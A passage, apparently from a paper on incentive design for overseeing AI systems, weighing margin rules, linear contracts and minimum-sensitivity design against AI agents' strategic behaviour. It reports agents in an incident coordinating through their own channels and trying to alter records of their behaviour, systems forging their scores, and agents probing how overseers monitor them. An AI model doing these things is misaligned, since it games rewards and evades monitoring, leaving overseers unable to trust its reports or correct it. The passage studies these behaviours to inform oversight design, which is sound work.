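The results for smooth rules are hard to transfer to such decisions because many of them assume strictly convex costs, under which a small change in the incentive causes a small change in behaviour. In Malenfant's game, models often switched completely between two actions within a narrow range of payoffs. The delta margin and the margin of Wu, Ma and colleagues suit such choices better, provided the overseer can list the system's actions and limit her error about its payoffs. The second condition nearly held for GPT-5.6 Sol in one simple game, but Fable 5 would have required a different objective rather than a slightly larger margin.

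In an open environment, the leader's list of possible actions is often the weaker assumption. The agents in the Hugging Face incident set up communication channels, divided up work and tried to alter records of their own behaviour. Carroll's linear contracts give the leader a guarantee even when some actions are unknown, but only if she pays for the output she values. If a system can forge its score, paying it a fixed share of that score does not give her this guarantee.

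Minimum-sensitivity design may be even less suitable, because it often relies on information hidden from the follower. An AI system may gain from discovering how its overseer scores or monitors it, and METR's finding about motive suggests that some agents will try very hard to do so. Before relying on such a rule, the overseer should therefore work out how it would perform if the system knew everything she knows.
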